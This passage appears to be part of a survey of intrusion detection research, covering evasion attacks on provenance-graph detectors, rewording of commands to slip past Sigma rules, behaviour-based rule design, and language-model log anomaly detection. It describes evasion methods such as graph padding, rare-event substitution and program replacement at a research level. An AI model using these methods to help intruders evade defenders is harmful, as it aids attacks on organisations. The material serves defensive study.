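The original attack graphs had only about 28,000 edges, compared with 295,000 for benign ones, so adding 300,000 edges brought the attack up to normal size, and counting events wouldn't reveal it. The researchers later evaded StreamSpot with 40,000 added edges by adding pieces in their usual proportions instead of in the order they appeared in the log. ProvDetector was the easiest to evade because the attacker has to fill only a fixed number of places, however large the graph is.

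A success rate of 100 percent is limited evidence here, because the 100 attack recordings are repetitions of a single attack. The DARPA intrusion was the only other attack tested. The main tests also assumed that the attacker could read the machine's logs.

The researchers relaxed some of these assumptions. They changed one important setting in each of three detectors without telling the simulated attacker, and reused the old evasive graphs. The graphs still evaded detection every time, except against one ProvDetector configuration that caught 14 percent of them. This test is weaker than it appears because a few of the altered detectors missed most attacks even without evasion.

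They also carried out an attack on virtual machines, using a script to visit legitimate websites before the rest of the attack. StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector raised no alarm, even when the attacker didn't know which sites the victim normally visited and chose other popular ones. ProvDetector selected some of those visits as unusual, but none of the paths it selected belonged to the attack.

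For comparison, they tried RL-S2V, a general-purpose method that learns by trial and error which edges to add to a graph. They ran it for seven days in each of several configurations, and it never evaded StreamSpot. Each attempt with their own method took less than two seconds. RL-S2V's creators had tested it only with one-edge changes, and searching for changes of 100,000 edges with its default settings would have required about 10,000 gigabytes of memory. Its failure is therefore poor evidence that StreamSpot is robust, but a developer who tested StreamSpot only with RL-S2V could easily have concluded otherwise. Neural networks had similarly seemed to resist the first gradient attack on PDF detectors.

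### Replacing rare events with common ones

Thousands of added events might attract attention. Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues (2023), in *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions*, looked for smaller changes. Their system, ProvNinja, finds the events that make an attack conspicuous and replaces them with sequences of more common events that achieve the same result. It also makes the processes involved behave more as they normally do.

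Suppose program A starts program T in only one of 10,000 runs, so a direct edge from A to T looks suspicious. But A often starts B, and B often starts T. If the attacker goes through B, T still runs and each edge is common, so a detector that scores edges separately finds nothing unusual. A monotonic score doesn't protect against this replacement or others.

ProvNinja reduced detection rates by an average of 57 percent while adding fewer than 150 events per attack. The researchers considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. The least informed had only public data, others could also query the detector, and the best informed had the detector's private training data and weights. The benign data included 13 months of activity from 86 machines with real users.

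Many of the attacks that worked in the feature space were impossible in practice. Of 211 candidates, only 22 passed all the feasibility checks. The others needed programs or privileges the attacker would not have, used programs that defenders block, or would have disturbed the monitoring software. This supports the objection that success rates measured on feature vectors exaggerate the threat, although an intruder needs only one version that works.

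### Retesting the published detectors

Goyal and colleagues started with detectors that could recognize the unmodified attacks. Later studies questioned how well such detectors work even when no one is trying to evade them. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading systems within one framework, identified nine shortcomings, and concluded that the systems were not viable for deployment, although recent papers had reported nearly perfect detection. A simple neural network, which was also lighter and faster, matched or beat the state of the art on five of seven DARPA datasets.

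Three of these researchers later described several evaluation problems in their paper on PIDSMaker. Neural networks can give quite different results when training starts from different random numbers, but most studies report a single run. Researchers may also tune their own system carefully and leave its competitors at their default settings. Bilot and colleagues point out that some systems choose the alarm threshold in a way that assumes an attack is present. For example, a procedure that always splits the scores into a high and a low group and labels the high group malicious will report an attack even on a day without one.

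The choice of labels matters at least as much. Some studies count everything near a malicious node as malicious, which gives a detector many more ways to be right. A DARPA recording called THEIA shows how much results can vary. Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MirGuard*, used labels that mark 25,362 of its nodes as malicious. They found that MAGIC, a graph neural network, had 98 percent precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and caught 99 percent of the malicious nodes. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* uses much narrower labels, with 129 malicious nodes among about 700,000, and its results look very different:

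| Detector | Malicious nodes found | Benign nodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NodLink | 26 | 258,300 |
| MAGIC | 20 | 97,300 |
| Orthrus | 4 | 0 |
| Velox, the simple network of Bilot and colleagues | 21 | 117 |
| ProvFusion, the paper's own detector | 91 | 2 |

With these labels, only about one in 4,900 of MAGIC's alarms is correct. The two studies also prepared the data differently, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Still, the two sets of figures would lead a buyer to opposite decisions about MAGIC.

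A detector can be useful even if it finds few nodes. *ORTHRUS* (2025) argues that companies have been reluctant to use these systems because of poor "quality of attribution", meaning that analysts must do too much work to trace an attack from the alarms and dismiss the false ones. Orthrus therefore reports a few nodes and follows their dependencies to reconstruct the attack. In a comparison with five other detectors, it reduced the number of nodes an analyst had to inspect by several orders of magnitude. Four reliable starting points may well be more useful than 26 hidden among 258,300 false ones. However, an attack with no such starting point goes unnoticed, as happened with one of the three attacks in the THEIA recording.

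### Detectors on a company's machines

*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five detectors would work on a machine other than the one they were trained on, using data from customers of a large technology company. The company's services cover about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux servers, so training and maintaining a separate detector for each would be expensive.

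Their main measure was the AUC, which they calculated from the scores $s$ of individual nodes:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(\text{malicious}) > s(\text{benign})\big)$$

ignoring ties. If two malicious nodes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign nodes score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, there are six pairs to compare. The malicious node has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value below 0.5, the level of guessing, means that benign nodes tend to look more suspicious than malicious ones.

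The researchers first recorded benign activity and a backdoor attack on isolated Windows and Linux machines, then varied the training data. Averaged over the five detectors, the AUC was as follows:

| Training data | Test data | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated Windows machine | Isolated Windows machine | 0.867 |
| A real user's Windows machine | Isolated Windows machine | 0.599 |
| Isolated Linux machine | Isolated Windows machine | 0.486 |
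| Isolated Linux machine | Isolated Linux machine | 0.506 |
| Isolated Windows machine | Isolated Linux machine | 0.642 |

Testing the detectors on a different host from the one they were trained on reduced their average AUC by 26.77 percentage points. Training on Linux and testing on Windows reduced it by 38.03 points, to roughly the level of guessing. Training on Windows and testing on Linux raised the average, probably because the Windows training data were more varied. The detectors had also done badly on Linux to begin with. These averages come from one attack on each platform, and results varied widely between detectors. Across hosts, FLASH's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.26, while NodLink's rose slightly.

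The real user's data made detection harder because the user, like the attacker, had downloaded files and made network connections, so these actions no longer looked unusual. A detector that measures unfamiliarity gets worse at finding an attack as its training data covers more normal activity. Xiao and colleagues measured this for MAGIC by counting the types of nodes and edges around each node. MAGIC did better when these counts differed more from the training data for malicious nodes than for benign ones. The correlation across datasets was about 0.7 after the researchers removed one outlier.

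They also tested the detectors on two real attacks on customers. In one, intruders used servers to mine cryptocurrency, and the average AUC was 0.61. In the other, an intruder had started stealing information before recording began, so the training data contained part of the attack, and the average AUC was 0.57. NodLink did much better than the others, with an AUC above 0.92 in both cases. It uses the text of command lines, and the miners had encoded theirs in a way that was rare among ordinary processes on that server.

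Even so, NodLink flagged about 40,000 benign processes in the mining case, along with 27,000 malicious ones. A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms, because AUC only measures how well the detector ranks nodes.

Xiao and colleagues then ran the detectors for a week on a machine whose benign activity changed every day. Three of the five wrongly flagged more than 23 percent of benign items. Orthrus stayed below 1 percent, and Kairos below 12 percent. About half of the false alarms from MAGIC and FLASH involved activity that had occurred in training but was rare. In one case, a Windows system process ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information, and each one triggered a false alarm.

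The DARPA recordings contain much less novelty than activity on a real machine. In one set, unknown events made up less than a fifth of the records for over 96 percent of processes. On a real machine, this was true of only about 65 percent of processes, and about 20 percent of all processes had nothing but unknown events.

The researchers reduced NodLink's false-positive rate from about 25 to 10 percent by grouping similar processes and dismissing any group with more than 20 members. But the mining attack produced thousands of malicious processes from only 112 distinct programs and files, so this rule might dismiss such an attack too.

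The study was also limited to data from one company. The researchers found the real attacks with a rule-based system, so they could not include attacks that such rules miss. They did not test an attacker who deliberately imitates benign activity.

### Replies to the evasion attacks

Goyal and colleagues suggested judging smaller parts of the graph. If a detector scores each node or edge separately, familiar activity elsewhere can't dilute a malicious node's score. Some evidence supports this. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* reports that Bilot and colleagues tried such mimicry attacks on several recent detectors and found that those scoring nodes or edges were largely unaffected.

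ProvFusion gives each node three scores, for how unusual its name and other attributes are, how unusual its position in the graph is, and how hard its interactions are to predict. Seven simple rules combine these scores, and ProvFusion flags the node if at least four of the rules flag it. Its developers replayed the published attack by Goyal and colleagues. ProvFusion still found every malicious node it had found before, and its false positives rose slightly, probably because some of the added edges looked odd in their new surroundings.

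This attack was designed for detectors that compare whole graphs, and nobody had adapted it to ProvFusion. The developers name adaptive evasion as the next challenge. An adapted attack might try to look normal by two of the three measures. ProvFusion missed one of the 17 attacks in its main tests, an intrusion on an Android phone. One node from that attack was more unusual in its position than 99 percent of benign nodes, but its attributes and interactions looked ordinary. Another node was unusual in all three respects but scored just below the threshold.

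ProvFusion scores a node's interactions by the least predictable one instead of the average. This gives it some protection against padding, because extra edges can't directly lower that score. However, the prediction for each edge depends on the vectors of the nodes at both ends, and these depend on their neighbors. An attacker may therefore be able to change the prediction by adding edges near the malicious node.

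In *MirGuard*, Sang and colleagues tested such nearby changes by adding edges between malicious and benign nodes. At the highest rate they tested, MAGIC's AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.745, even though MAGIC scores individual nodes. Scoring nodes separately protects against padding in distant parts of the graph, but much less against padding beside the malicious node.

MirGuard, their proposed fix, trains on altered copies of each graph, made by adding or removing nodes and edges and exchanging features. It learns to give copies of the same graph similar vectors and unrelated graphs different ones. Its AUC was at least 0.96 in every test. In the test with added edges, its AUC was 0.972 and its precision fell from 98 to 86 percent, while MAGIC's precision was 33 percent.

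The researchers tested five kinds of manipulation, three during detection and two that corrupted the training data. They modeled these on earlier studies and used the same ones against every detector, without adapting any to MirGuard. The manipulations also resemble the changes MirGuard is trained on, so the results may be a poor guide to how it handles others. Adversarial training has the same limitation. The heaviest manipulations changed half of the nodes or edges, while even the smaller amount of padding used against StreamSpot more than doubled the size of the attack graph.

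MirGuard's rules for altering graphs exclude impossible events, such as a file contacting the network without a process. But they don't ensure that the activity still has the same effect. Adding an edge in which a process reads a file is always allowed, even if that read would steal data. Training then makes the vectors for the original and altered versions more similar. And since MirGuard represents a node only by its type, it can't distinguish a password file from any other file.

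R-CAID (Goyal, Wang and Bates, 2024) tries to restore the lost history by including the root causes of activity. *PIDSMaker* offers a similar step that connects nodes directly to their root causes. In the earlier example, such a connection would put the hijacked browser back into process D's neighborhood, no matter how many processes the intruder had started in between.

*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) learns a profile of normal behavior for each identity, such as a program's name, a file's path or a network port. A detector that only checks whether a process behaves like a process can't distinguish `cat`, which reads files, from the web server nginx, which communicates over the network. If `cat` starts to behave like nginx, ProvAgent raises an alarm and can report which identity the behavior resembles. These profiles are closer to the meaning of an event than a general measure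 of unfamiliarity, although ProvAgent still learns them from past correlations.

ProvAgent did better than six other detectors on the DARPA recordings. The attackers in those exercises acted years before ProvAgent existed, so they could not have adapted to it. An attacker adapting to it would look for a program whose normal work resembles the attack. A backup program, for instance, reads many private files and sends them to another machine, as a data thief does.

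One of ProvAgent's inputs could also be open to dilution. For each node, ProvAgent divides the count of each type of action by the length of the vector of counts. A process that starts three programs and reads four files has the values 0.6 and 0.8. If it reads 400 files instead, the value for starting programs falls below 0.01. ProvAgent merges some repeated events and has other inputs, so dilution may not change the final label. It also passes its alarms to a team of language models, which can dismiss false ones and search for steps that the detector missed. But the search starts from an alarm, so the language models don't investigate an attack that raises none.

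## From 2024: detection rules that match the wording of a command

Most organizations look for intruders with a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects events from many computers and checks them against rules that experts write. These rules are a useful comparison for learned classifiers because they aren't learned from data; a person who knows what an attack does decides what each rule looks for. Yet many of the rules have the same weakness as the classifiers, so training can't be its only cause.

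### A condition on the fields of one event

A typical rule is a condition on the fields of a single event. Often this event is the start of a program, which Windows can record along with the program's file, the program that started it and the command line, the text that tells the program what to do. Suppose an invented program P changes a protected file F when its command line contains the option k. A rule for the event $e$ might be

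$$\text{alarm}(e) \iff \text{program}(e) = \text{P} \ \text{ and } \ \text{command line}(e) \text{ contains k}$$

The rule's author wants to detect changes to F. But Windows records the event when P starts, before it changes anything, and the event has no field for what P does next. The author therefore writes a condition on the text that usually comes before the change. The author chooses this text based on an understanding of the attack, but the rule contains only the text.

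In *You Cannot Escape Me* (2024), Uetz, Herzog and colleagues examined rules of this kind from Sigma, a public collection of rules that software can translate for different SIEMs. In the rules they studied, 45 percent of the search conditions applied to the command line and 29 percent to the program's file path.

### How many rules an attacker can evade

The researchers tested all 292 Sigma rules for program starts on Windows as of February 2021. On a test machine, they carried out the action each rule describes and checked that the rule matched. Then they looked for another command line that did exactly the same thing without triggering that rule or any additional one.

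| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaded completely | 110 | 38% |
| Evaded in part, because the rule had alternatives that still matched | 19 | 7% |
| Evasion possible but not confirmed | 51 | 17% |
| Rule faulty from the start | 12 | 4% |
| No evasion found | 100 | 34% |

All the evasions changed only the text of the command line. They added characters that the program ignores, replaced an option with a synonym, left out unnecessary characters, reordered the options or wrote a value in another notation. An attacker could make any of these changes by accident, for example by preferring the long form of an option. An attacker who wants to evade a public rule can download it and test commands against it privately, without gradients or queries to the victim's system.

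Uetz and colleagues think this problem is inherent in this kind of detection, because no rule writer can anticipate every way to write a command. Their percentages may not hold for the current Sigma collection. In the conference talk *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz (2024) put it at about 3,000 rules, compared with 707 at the time of the analysis.

### Learning from near misses

Their remedy, AMIDES, adds a learned classifier to the ordinary rules. The classifier trains on the text in the rules as malicious examples and the organization's own past events as benign ones, so nobody has to collect attacks.

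AMIDES first removes quotation marks and similar characters from each command line. It splits the rest into words, discards long numbers and very long strings, and gives rare words more weight than common ones. In the simplest form of this weighting, a word that occurs $c$ times in a command line has the weight

$$w = c \,\ln\frac{N}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of command lines in the collection and $n$ is the number that contain the word. If there are 1,000 command lines, a word found in 500 of them has a weight of 0.7, and a word found in two has a weight of 6.2. A support vector machine then learns to separate the rules from the benign events.

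Suppose a rule requires the words P, k and r, and an attacker replaces r with a synonym. The rule no longer matches, but AMIDES can still raise an alarm if P and k rarely occur together in the organization's benign events. Reordering the words doesn't affect AMIDES, because its weights don't record word order.

The similarity helps because an exact rule treats a command as benign if it differs even slightly from the rule's text. The benign events show how far a detector can relax the rule before it flags ordinary work. An attacker can also change the text only within limits, since the program must still be able to parse its instructions. AMIDES therefore relies on a correlation whose cause its designers can explain, as Sommer and Paxson recommended.

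The researchers trained AMIDES on two weeks of events from a network with more than 50,000 users, then tested it on the next two weeks and on 512 evasions they had written. It caught 358 of the evasions, or 70 percent, and raised no false alarms on 74.4 million benign events. For 95 percent of the evasions it caught, the ten rules it ranked highest included the one the attacker had evaded, which gives an analyst a starting point for investigating.

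The evasions came from a test laboratory and the benign events from the real network, so a classifier could have told them apart by the computers' names. To prevent this, the researchers gave AMIDES only the command line.

The absence of false alarms is impressive, but the benign events contained only 266 different program names and came from machines that mainly ran a remotely controlled browser and related applications. Administrators' computers would probably produce more commands that resemble the ones the rules detect.

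Even on this data, raising the detection rate to 75 percent would have meant accepting about nine false alarms for each correct one. Over two weeks, the researchers would have caught about 26 more evasions and received about 3,500 false alarms.

They also point out that an attacker might pad a command with words that the program ignores but that are common in benign commands. They thought this would be difficult in practice, because an attacker has only one chance to avoid detection, and left it for later work.

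Other detectors that learn from command lines can be much more fragile. *SENTINEL* (2026) cites one, LOLWTC, whose accuracy fell from about 94 percent in validation to 48 percent on disguised commands because the disguise destroyed the features it used.

### Reaching the same effect with another program

The evasions written for AMIDES mostly keep the program and disguise its instructions. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Shoaib, Muthusamy and colleagues (2026) built SPECTRA, which can also replace the program with another that has the same effect. It is intended for red teams, the testers who attack an organization at its request. *SENTINEL* mentions a public catalog of more than 347 Windows programs that attackers can misuse, so there are many possible replacements, although only a few will suit any particular task.

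The researchers compared SPECTRA with the AMIDES method of writing evasions, again on Sigma rules for program starts:

| Measure | AMIDES method | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Rules covered | 37.6% | 72.9% |
| Evasions that de-obfuscation tools reversed | 78.1% | 4.5% |
| Evasions that the best evasion detector caught, with no false positives | 69.9% | 22.7% |

The 69.9 percent equals 358 out of 512, so the detector was presumably AMIDES itself.

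De-obfuscation tools try to recover the plain text of a disguised command. Let $n(x)$ be the plain text of command $x$ and $s(x)$ its effect. If two commands run under the same conditions, then

$$n(x) = n(y) \ \Longrightarrow\ s(x) = s(y)$$

but the reverse does not hold, because two different plain texts can have the same effect. Removing a disguise requires knowledge of how a program reads its command line. To recognize equal effects, a detector needs to know what different programs do, and the commands themselves may not contain that information.

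Suppose another program, Q, can also change the file F, using the option m. The table compares the original rule with one that reads the plain text and one that uses a record of changes to F:

| Activity | Original rule | Rule on the plain text | Rule on changes to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| P changes F, using k | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| P changes F, using k in disguise | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
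| Q changes F, using m | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| A software update changes F | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |

SPECTRA's results fit the third row. The variants usually had no disguise to remove, and a detector based on similar words had far fewer of them to find. It still caught more than a fifth of the variants, perhaps because some words, such as the name of the target file, stayed the same.

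The share of real intruders who would escape could be lower than three quarters, because the detector looked at one kind of event and a real intrusion usually produces many kinds. A replacement program may also leave traces that the original did not.

### Rules on behavior the attack can't avoid

Someone could add Q to the rule, but the attacker might then find a third program. The last column of the table suggests detecting the effect itself instead. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has developed a method for writing rules that do this.

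Its main example is the scheduled task, an instruction to Windows to run a program at a certain time. Intruders can use one to keep their software running. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* explains that a rule that looks for the command-line tool for scheduling tasks is easier to evade than one that looks for the event Windows records when it creates a task, because an attacker may not use the command line.

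Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, recommend looking for a "spanning set", a set of observable events that occurs however an attacker carries out the technique. Among these sets, they recommend choosing first for difficulty of evasion and then for specificity to malicious activity. This resembles the search for conserved features in malware, except that an expert works out which events are necessary instead of testing this by removing features one at a time.

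It is hard to establish whether a set of rules covers every method. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) calls each behaviorally distinct way of carrying out a technique an "implementation". For example, an intruder might schedule a task through a scripting language or by changing the Windows registry directly. Feffer proposes counting how many implementations a rule can detect. If a technique has eight known implementations and an organization's rules detect two, its coverage is 2/8, even though many security teams would mark the technique as covered. The center builds its catalog from published attacks and tests, so rules with a perfect score could still miss an implementation that nobody has published.

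### The cost in false alarms

Events that an attacker can't avoid may also be common in ordinary work. If legitimate software creates 5,000 scheduled tasks a day on a company's computers and an intruder creates one, a rule that reports every new task will catch the intruder but raise 5,000 false alarms. The original text rule may raise only a few. Feffer therefore measures precision separately from robustness, which is how hard a rule is to evade.

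The usual remedy is to add exceptions for known harmless activity. Adams and colleagues warn that these should depend only on values that are hard for an attacker to change. For example, if a rule ignores tasks with a certain name, an attacker can evade it by using that name. A rule with exceptions also loses the protection against padding that a purely positive rule has.

Some techniques leave the same traces whether the purpose is harmful or not. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) calls these "ambiguous techniques" and recommends judging intent from surrounding events. *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2025) includes a method for combining techniques that often occur together, similar to HOLMES's attack-stage rules. This can reduce false alarms, but the organization has to record the necessary events and link them correctly.

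### The cost in data collection

Cunningham and Feffer look for the smallest set of logs that can separate malicious from benign uses of a technique. To be worth collecting, a log must contain the right information and be detailed, timely and hard to evade enough to justify the effort. They leave financial cost out of their score because it varies so much between organizations.

*Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) measured what difference the available data can make. Its system, Encore, generates detection rules from public code that demonstrates how to exploit a vulnerability. Some rules match only the request an attacker sends to a vulnerable part of a web service. Stricter rules also require the request's harmful content, or look for what the exploit does on the server.

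The researchers tested Encore on 45 vulnerabilities and on 27,081 harmless requests, most of which deliberately used the vulnerable features. With all its rules enabled, Encore found attacks on 43 of the vulnerabilities but also flagged harmless requests 9,113 times. The stricter rules never flagged a harmless request, but they found attacks on only 12 vulnerabilities.

Missing data accounts for part of this gap. The demonstration code for 19 vulnerabilities contained a recognizable harmful fragment, but rules for harmful content found only eight of the 19. Many of the web logs recorded only the first line of each request, but the fragment is often in the body. The rules succeeded in all seven cases where the researchers had recorded the bodies themselves.

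For six of those seven, the researchers then repeated the request with a harmless value in place of the harmful one. The broad rules matched both versions, while the stricter rules matched only the attacks. The two versions have the same destination but different effects, so the test shows directly which rules depend on the harmful content.

The researchers also altered each of ten attacks in 11 ways adapted from the AMIDES and SPECTRA evasions. Encore's full set of rules caught 105 of the 110 variants. But every variant still requested the same resource by the same method as the original attack, so this mainly tested whether Encore can detect disguised attacks, not whether it can recognize a different way to achieve the same effect.

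None of the changes affected ProvG, another system in the test, because it replaces the names in a graph with broad types and so ignores the details that the changes altered. But it needed some of those details to tell one attack from another. It had found only five of the ten original attacks, and it matched the wrong vulnerability in 45 cases, while Encore made no such mismatches in this test.

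## Up to 2026: from log templates to language models that read events

Many programs write log messages for people to read, and these messages often state in words what happened. DeepLog, an influential detector that Min Du and colleagues published in 2017, discards most of the words. It starts with a parser, which reduces each message to its log template, the fixed part left after removing names, numbers and addresses. Each template gets a number, and a neural network learns which number usually comes next. If $e_t$ is the template at position $t$, the network uses the previous $h$ templates to estimate

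$$P(e_t = k \mid e_{t-h}, \dots, e_{t-1})$$

for every template $k$. DeepLog raises an alarm if the template that actually arrives is not among the few most likely ones.

Suppose templates 3 and 7 have just arrived, and the network gives template 12 a probability of 0.9, template 5 a probability of 0.08 and template 9 a probability of 0.001. If DeepLog accepts the two most likely templates, template 5 passes and template 9 raises an alarm. This is close to the 1996 method, with template numbers instead of system calls and probabilities instead of stored patterns.

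### What a template number leaves out

Here are two messages that a login service might write:

| Message | Template | Number |
|---|---|---|
| `Accepted password for maria from 10.0.0.5` | `Accepted password for <*> from <*>` | 7 |
| `Accepted password for root from 203.0.113.9` | `Accepted password for <*> from <*>` | 7 |

In the first, an ordinary user logs in from inside the company's network. In the second, someone logs in as the administrator from an outside address, which is much more worrying. Both messages become 7, so a model of template sequences can't tell them apart. DeepLog has a separate model for the values in messages, but Jabri, Ma and colleagues explain in *LogSemFuse* (2026) that most log detectors use only the sequence of templates.

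The number also hides the fixed words. If "Failed password" is template 8, the numbers 7 and 8 don't show that both templates concern logins or that one is a refusal. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out in *NLLog* that a label such as E23 doesn't show who acted, what they did or how serious it was unless someone looks it up. If a software update changes "Accepted password" to "Password accepted", the parser may create template 31. DeepLog has never seen that number, so it may raise an alarm although logins work as before.

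Published scores are a poor guide to how much this matters. On BGL, the supercomputer log, DeepLog had an F1 score of 86 percent when Ndichu and colleagues tested it and 96 percent when Jabri and colleagues did. Ndichu's team cut the log into blocks of 100 lines, and about 10 percent of the blocks were anomalous. Jabri's team grouped messages by computer, which made about two thirds of the groups anomalous.

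### From numbers to sentences

One fix is to keep the template's words and convert them into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts used in similar ways. Detectors such as LogRobust and NeuralLog use embeddings, and NeuralLog doesn't need a parser. "Password accepted" then gets nearly the same numbers as "Accepted password", so the software update is less likely to cause an alarm. But "Failed password" may be close to both, because all three phrases contain "password" and appear in similar places. Embeddings reflect how people use words, and WATSON's vectors reflect how programs use files, but neither is quite the same as what an event does.

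NLLog first rewrites each template as a sentence that gives the actor, the action and the severity. For example, it turns a terse record of an operating-system crash on the BGL machine into "Kernel runtime system encountered a panic and halted execution (fatal)." Fixed rules do the rewriting, so the same template always produces the same sentence. A small language model then converts each sentence $i$ into an embedding $v_i$, and NLLog represents a whole session, or group of related events, by the weighted average

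$$u = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is larger for sentences with rare words. A set of decision trees then labels the session, and NLLog lists the sentences that contributed most to that label.

On BGL, replacing template numbers with sentences raised the F1 score from 88.5 to 97 percent and cut the false-positive rate from 2.4 to 0.2 percent. This is good evidence that the words help, but some of the gain may come from the severity label alone, since a programmer who marked a message "fatal" had already judged how bad it was.

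The result on HDFS, the file-system log, is harder to interpret. Template numbers alone gave an F1 score of 99.8 percent, and so did the sentences. But when the researchers turned off their specific rewriting rules and put each raw template into a generic frame, the score fell to 69.5 percent. The likely reason is that the generic sentences gave different events very similar embeddings. Lost meaning can't explain the fall, because a raw template contains more meaning than a number. Classification apparently required inputs that distinguished the events, but little information about what the events meant. Writing the specific rules also took a lot of manual work for a small log, since 36 of the 44 templates needed their own wording.

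Both of these logs mostly record technical failures, on which much simpler detectors also do well. Ndichu and colleagues therefore added a security dataset of about 2.7 million alerts from eight multi-stage attacks. On this dataset, NLLog used only the names of the alerts and found 87.4 percent of the anomalous sessions. A linear classifier that weighted the words in those names found the same share, but its false-positive rate was 0.77 percent, compared with 0.14 percent for NLLog.

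NLLog would probably still give the two logins in the table the same sentence, because it masks addresses and the parser removes names. It also ignores the order of events, so its designers exclude attacks that consist of individually harmless events in an unusual order.

The averaging also lets an attacker dilute the evidence with padding, as with Unicorn. In a test with 50 percent padding, NLLog found 93.5 percent of the anomalous HDFS sessions, down from 100 percent.

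### What the added evidence contributes

LogSemFuse leaves an existing detector as it is and combines its verdict with three others:

| Source of the verdict | How it works |
|---|---|
| Existing detector | DeepLog or a similar system judges the session as usual |
| Event patterns | Ordinary code looks for runs of one to three templates that were typical of anomalous sessions in training |
| Rules | A language model describes groups of similar anomalies as rules, which ordinary code then applies |
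| Language model | GPT-4o mini compares the behavior it would expect with the behavior in the session |

LogSemFuse raises an alarm when any verdict is positive, when all are, or when there are enough votes, depending on which rule works best on validation data.

Jabri and colleagues tried it with four detectors on three public logs. It improved 11 of the 12 combinations, and the twelfth was already perfect. It also caught 2,056 of the 2,081 anomalies that the detectors had missed. In one of the missed sessions, five messages about a failed job scheduler appeared among 44 routine ones, and the original detector's average score stayed just below the threshold.

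The researchers then removed one source at a time. Without the language model's own verdicts, results on BGL didn't change, and F1 scores on HDFS fell by at most 0.02. The largest drop was from 0.99 to 0.90, for one detector on the third log. Removing the event patterns lowered scores much more, with one detector falling from 0.99 to 0.36 on HDFS. Much of the improvement therefore came from sequences of template numbers that had previously occurred with the label "anomalous", which is the kind of correlation that semantic evidence was supposed to improve on. Those patterns also require labeled anomalies, which DeepLog doesn't need for training. The rules written by the language model were more useful than its verdicts, since F1 scores on BGL fell from 1.00 to between 0.95 and 0.97 without the rules.

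Fourteen researchers and developers rated the overall quality of LogSemFuse's explanations at 4.13 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.06 for explanations from GPT-4o mini alone. A highly rated explanation can still be wrong, but LogSemFuse can also show which pattern or rule matched, so an analyst can check the match against the log.

### Tuning and prompting

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) surveys several ways to adapt a language model to this work. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters using examples of the task. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged and puts instructions, perhaps with a few examples, in the input. Retrieval adds relevant documents to the input, and an agent can also use tools, for instance to search for more logs.

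In *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (September 2026), Li, Wang and Lu compared fine-tuning and prompting on BGL, HDFS and Thunderbird, another supercomputer log. They adapted the models on earlier messages and tested them on later ones. The table gives F1 scores. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added parameters.

| Method | BGL | HDFS | Thunderbird |
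|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 60.9% | 64.2% | 47.6% |
| Instructions with examples | 67.0% | 67.5% | 44.9% |
| Instructions to reason step by step | 65.3% | 64.9% | 52.6% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 99.6% | 98.9% | 98.2% |

The scores for these prompts may even be too high, because the researchers left out answers that contained no valid label. But the largest model in the study had only 8 billion parameters, so the table doesn't show how well a leading model of late 2026 could do with a prompt.

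A prompted model may also understand a message without knowing which faults a particular supercomputer's operators counted as anomalies. Fine-tuning supplies that information through the labels, but the tuned model doesn't necessarily understand the messages. Six models of very different sizes and designs all scored between 98.0 and 98.1 percent on Thunderbird, and on BGL just reporting unfamiliar event types works about as well.

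Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the data contain noise. They altered the structure of the logs, the meaning of messages or the labels, at rates of 5, 15 and 25 percent. Their measure of robustness compares the F1 scores with and without noise:

$$E_{\text{noise}} = 100\left(1 - \frac{|F1_{\text{clean}} - F1_{\text{noisy}}|}{F1_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

The stability measure gives 99.9 if noise reduces the F1 score from 98.9 to 98.8 percent. A LoRA-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters averaged 99.92, so noise barely reduced its F1 score. Structural noise did less damage than semantic or label noise, especially at higher rates. Because the measure reflects only stability, prompting for step-by-step reasoning scored 100 despite an average F1 score of 61 percent.

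A model that reads the words should be more sensitive to changes in meaning than to changes in structure, but so should a model that depends on a few keywords. Stability isn't always desirable either, because the right label may change if the noise turns a report of success into a report of failure. Random noise is also a much weaker test than an attacker who chooses which messages to change.

### Surprise as a sign of attack

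Because a language model predicts text one piece, or token, at a time, a detector can use it much as DeepLog uses its network. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity. For a log entry with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and context $c$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)\right)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gave each token. An entry of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each has a perplexity of 2. If the second token's probability is 0.01 instead, the perplexity is about 14.

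In *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this measure and called it CAPTAIN, the same name as the older tag-based system. They first tried to replicate AIRTAG, an earlier language-model detector, on ten recordings of attacks. They found that each malicious entry in its training and test files still ended with a plus sign and each benign one with a minus sign, and that a filter for removing false alarms depended on these signs. The malicious entries in all ten recordings also contained the same few names, such as one domain, one network address and one program file, so a model could recognize attacks in the test data by remembering names from training.

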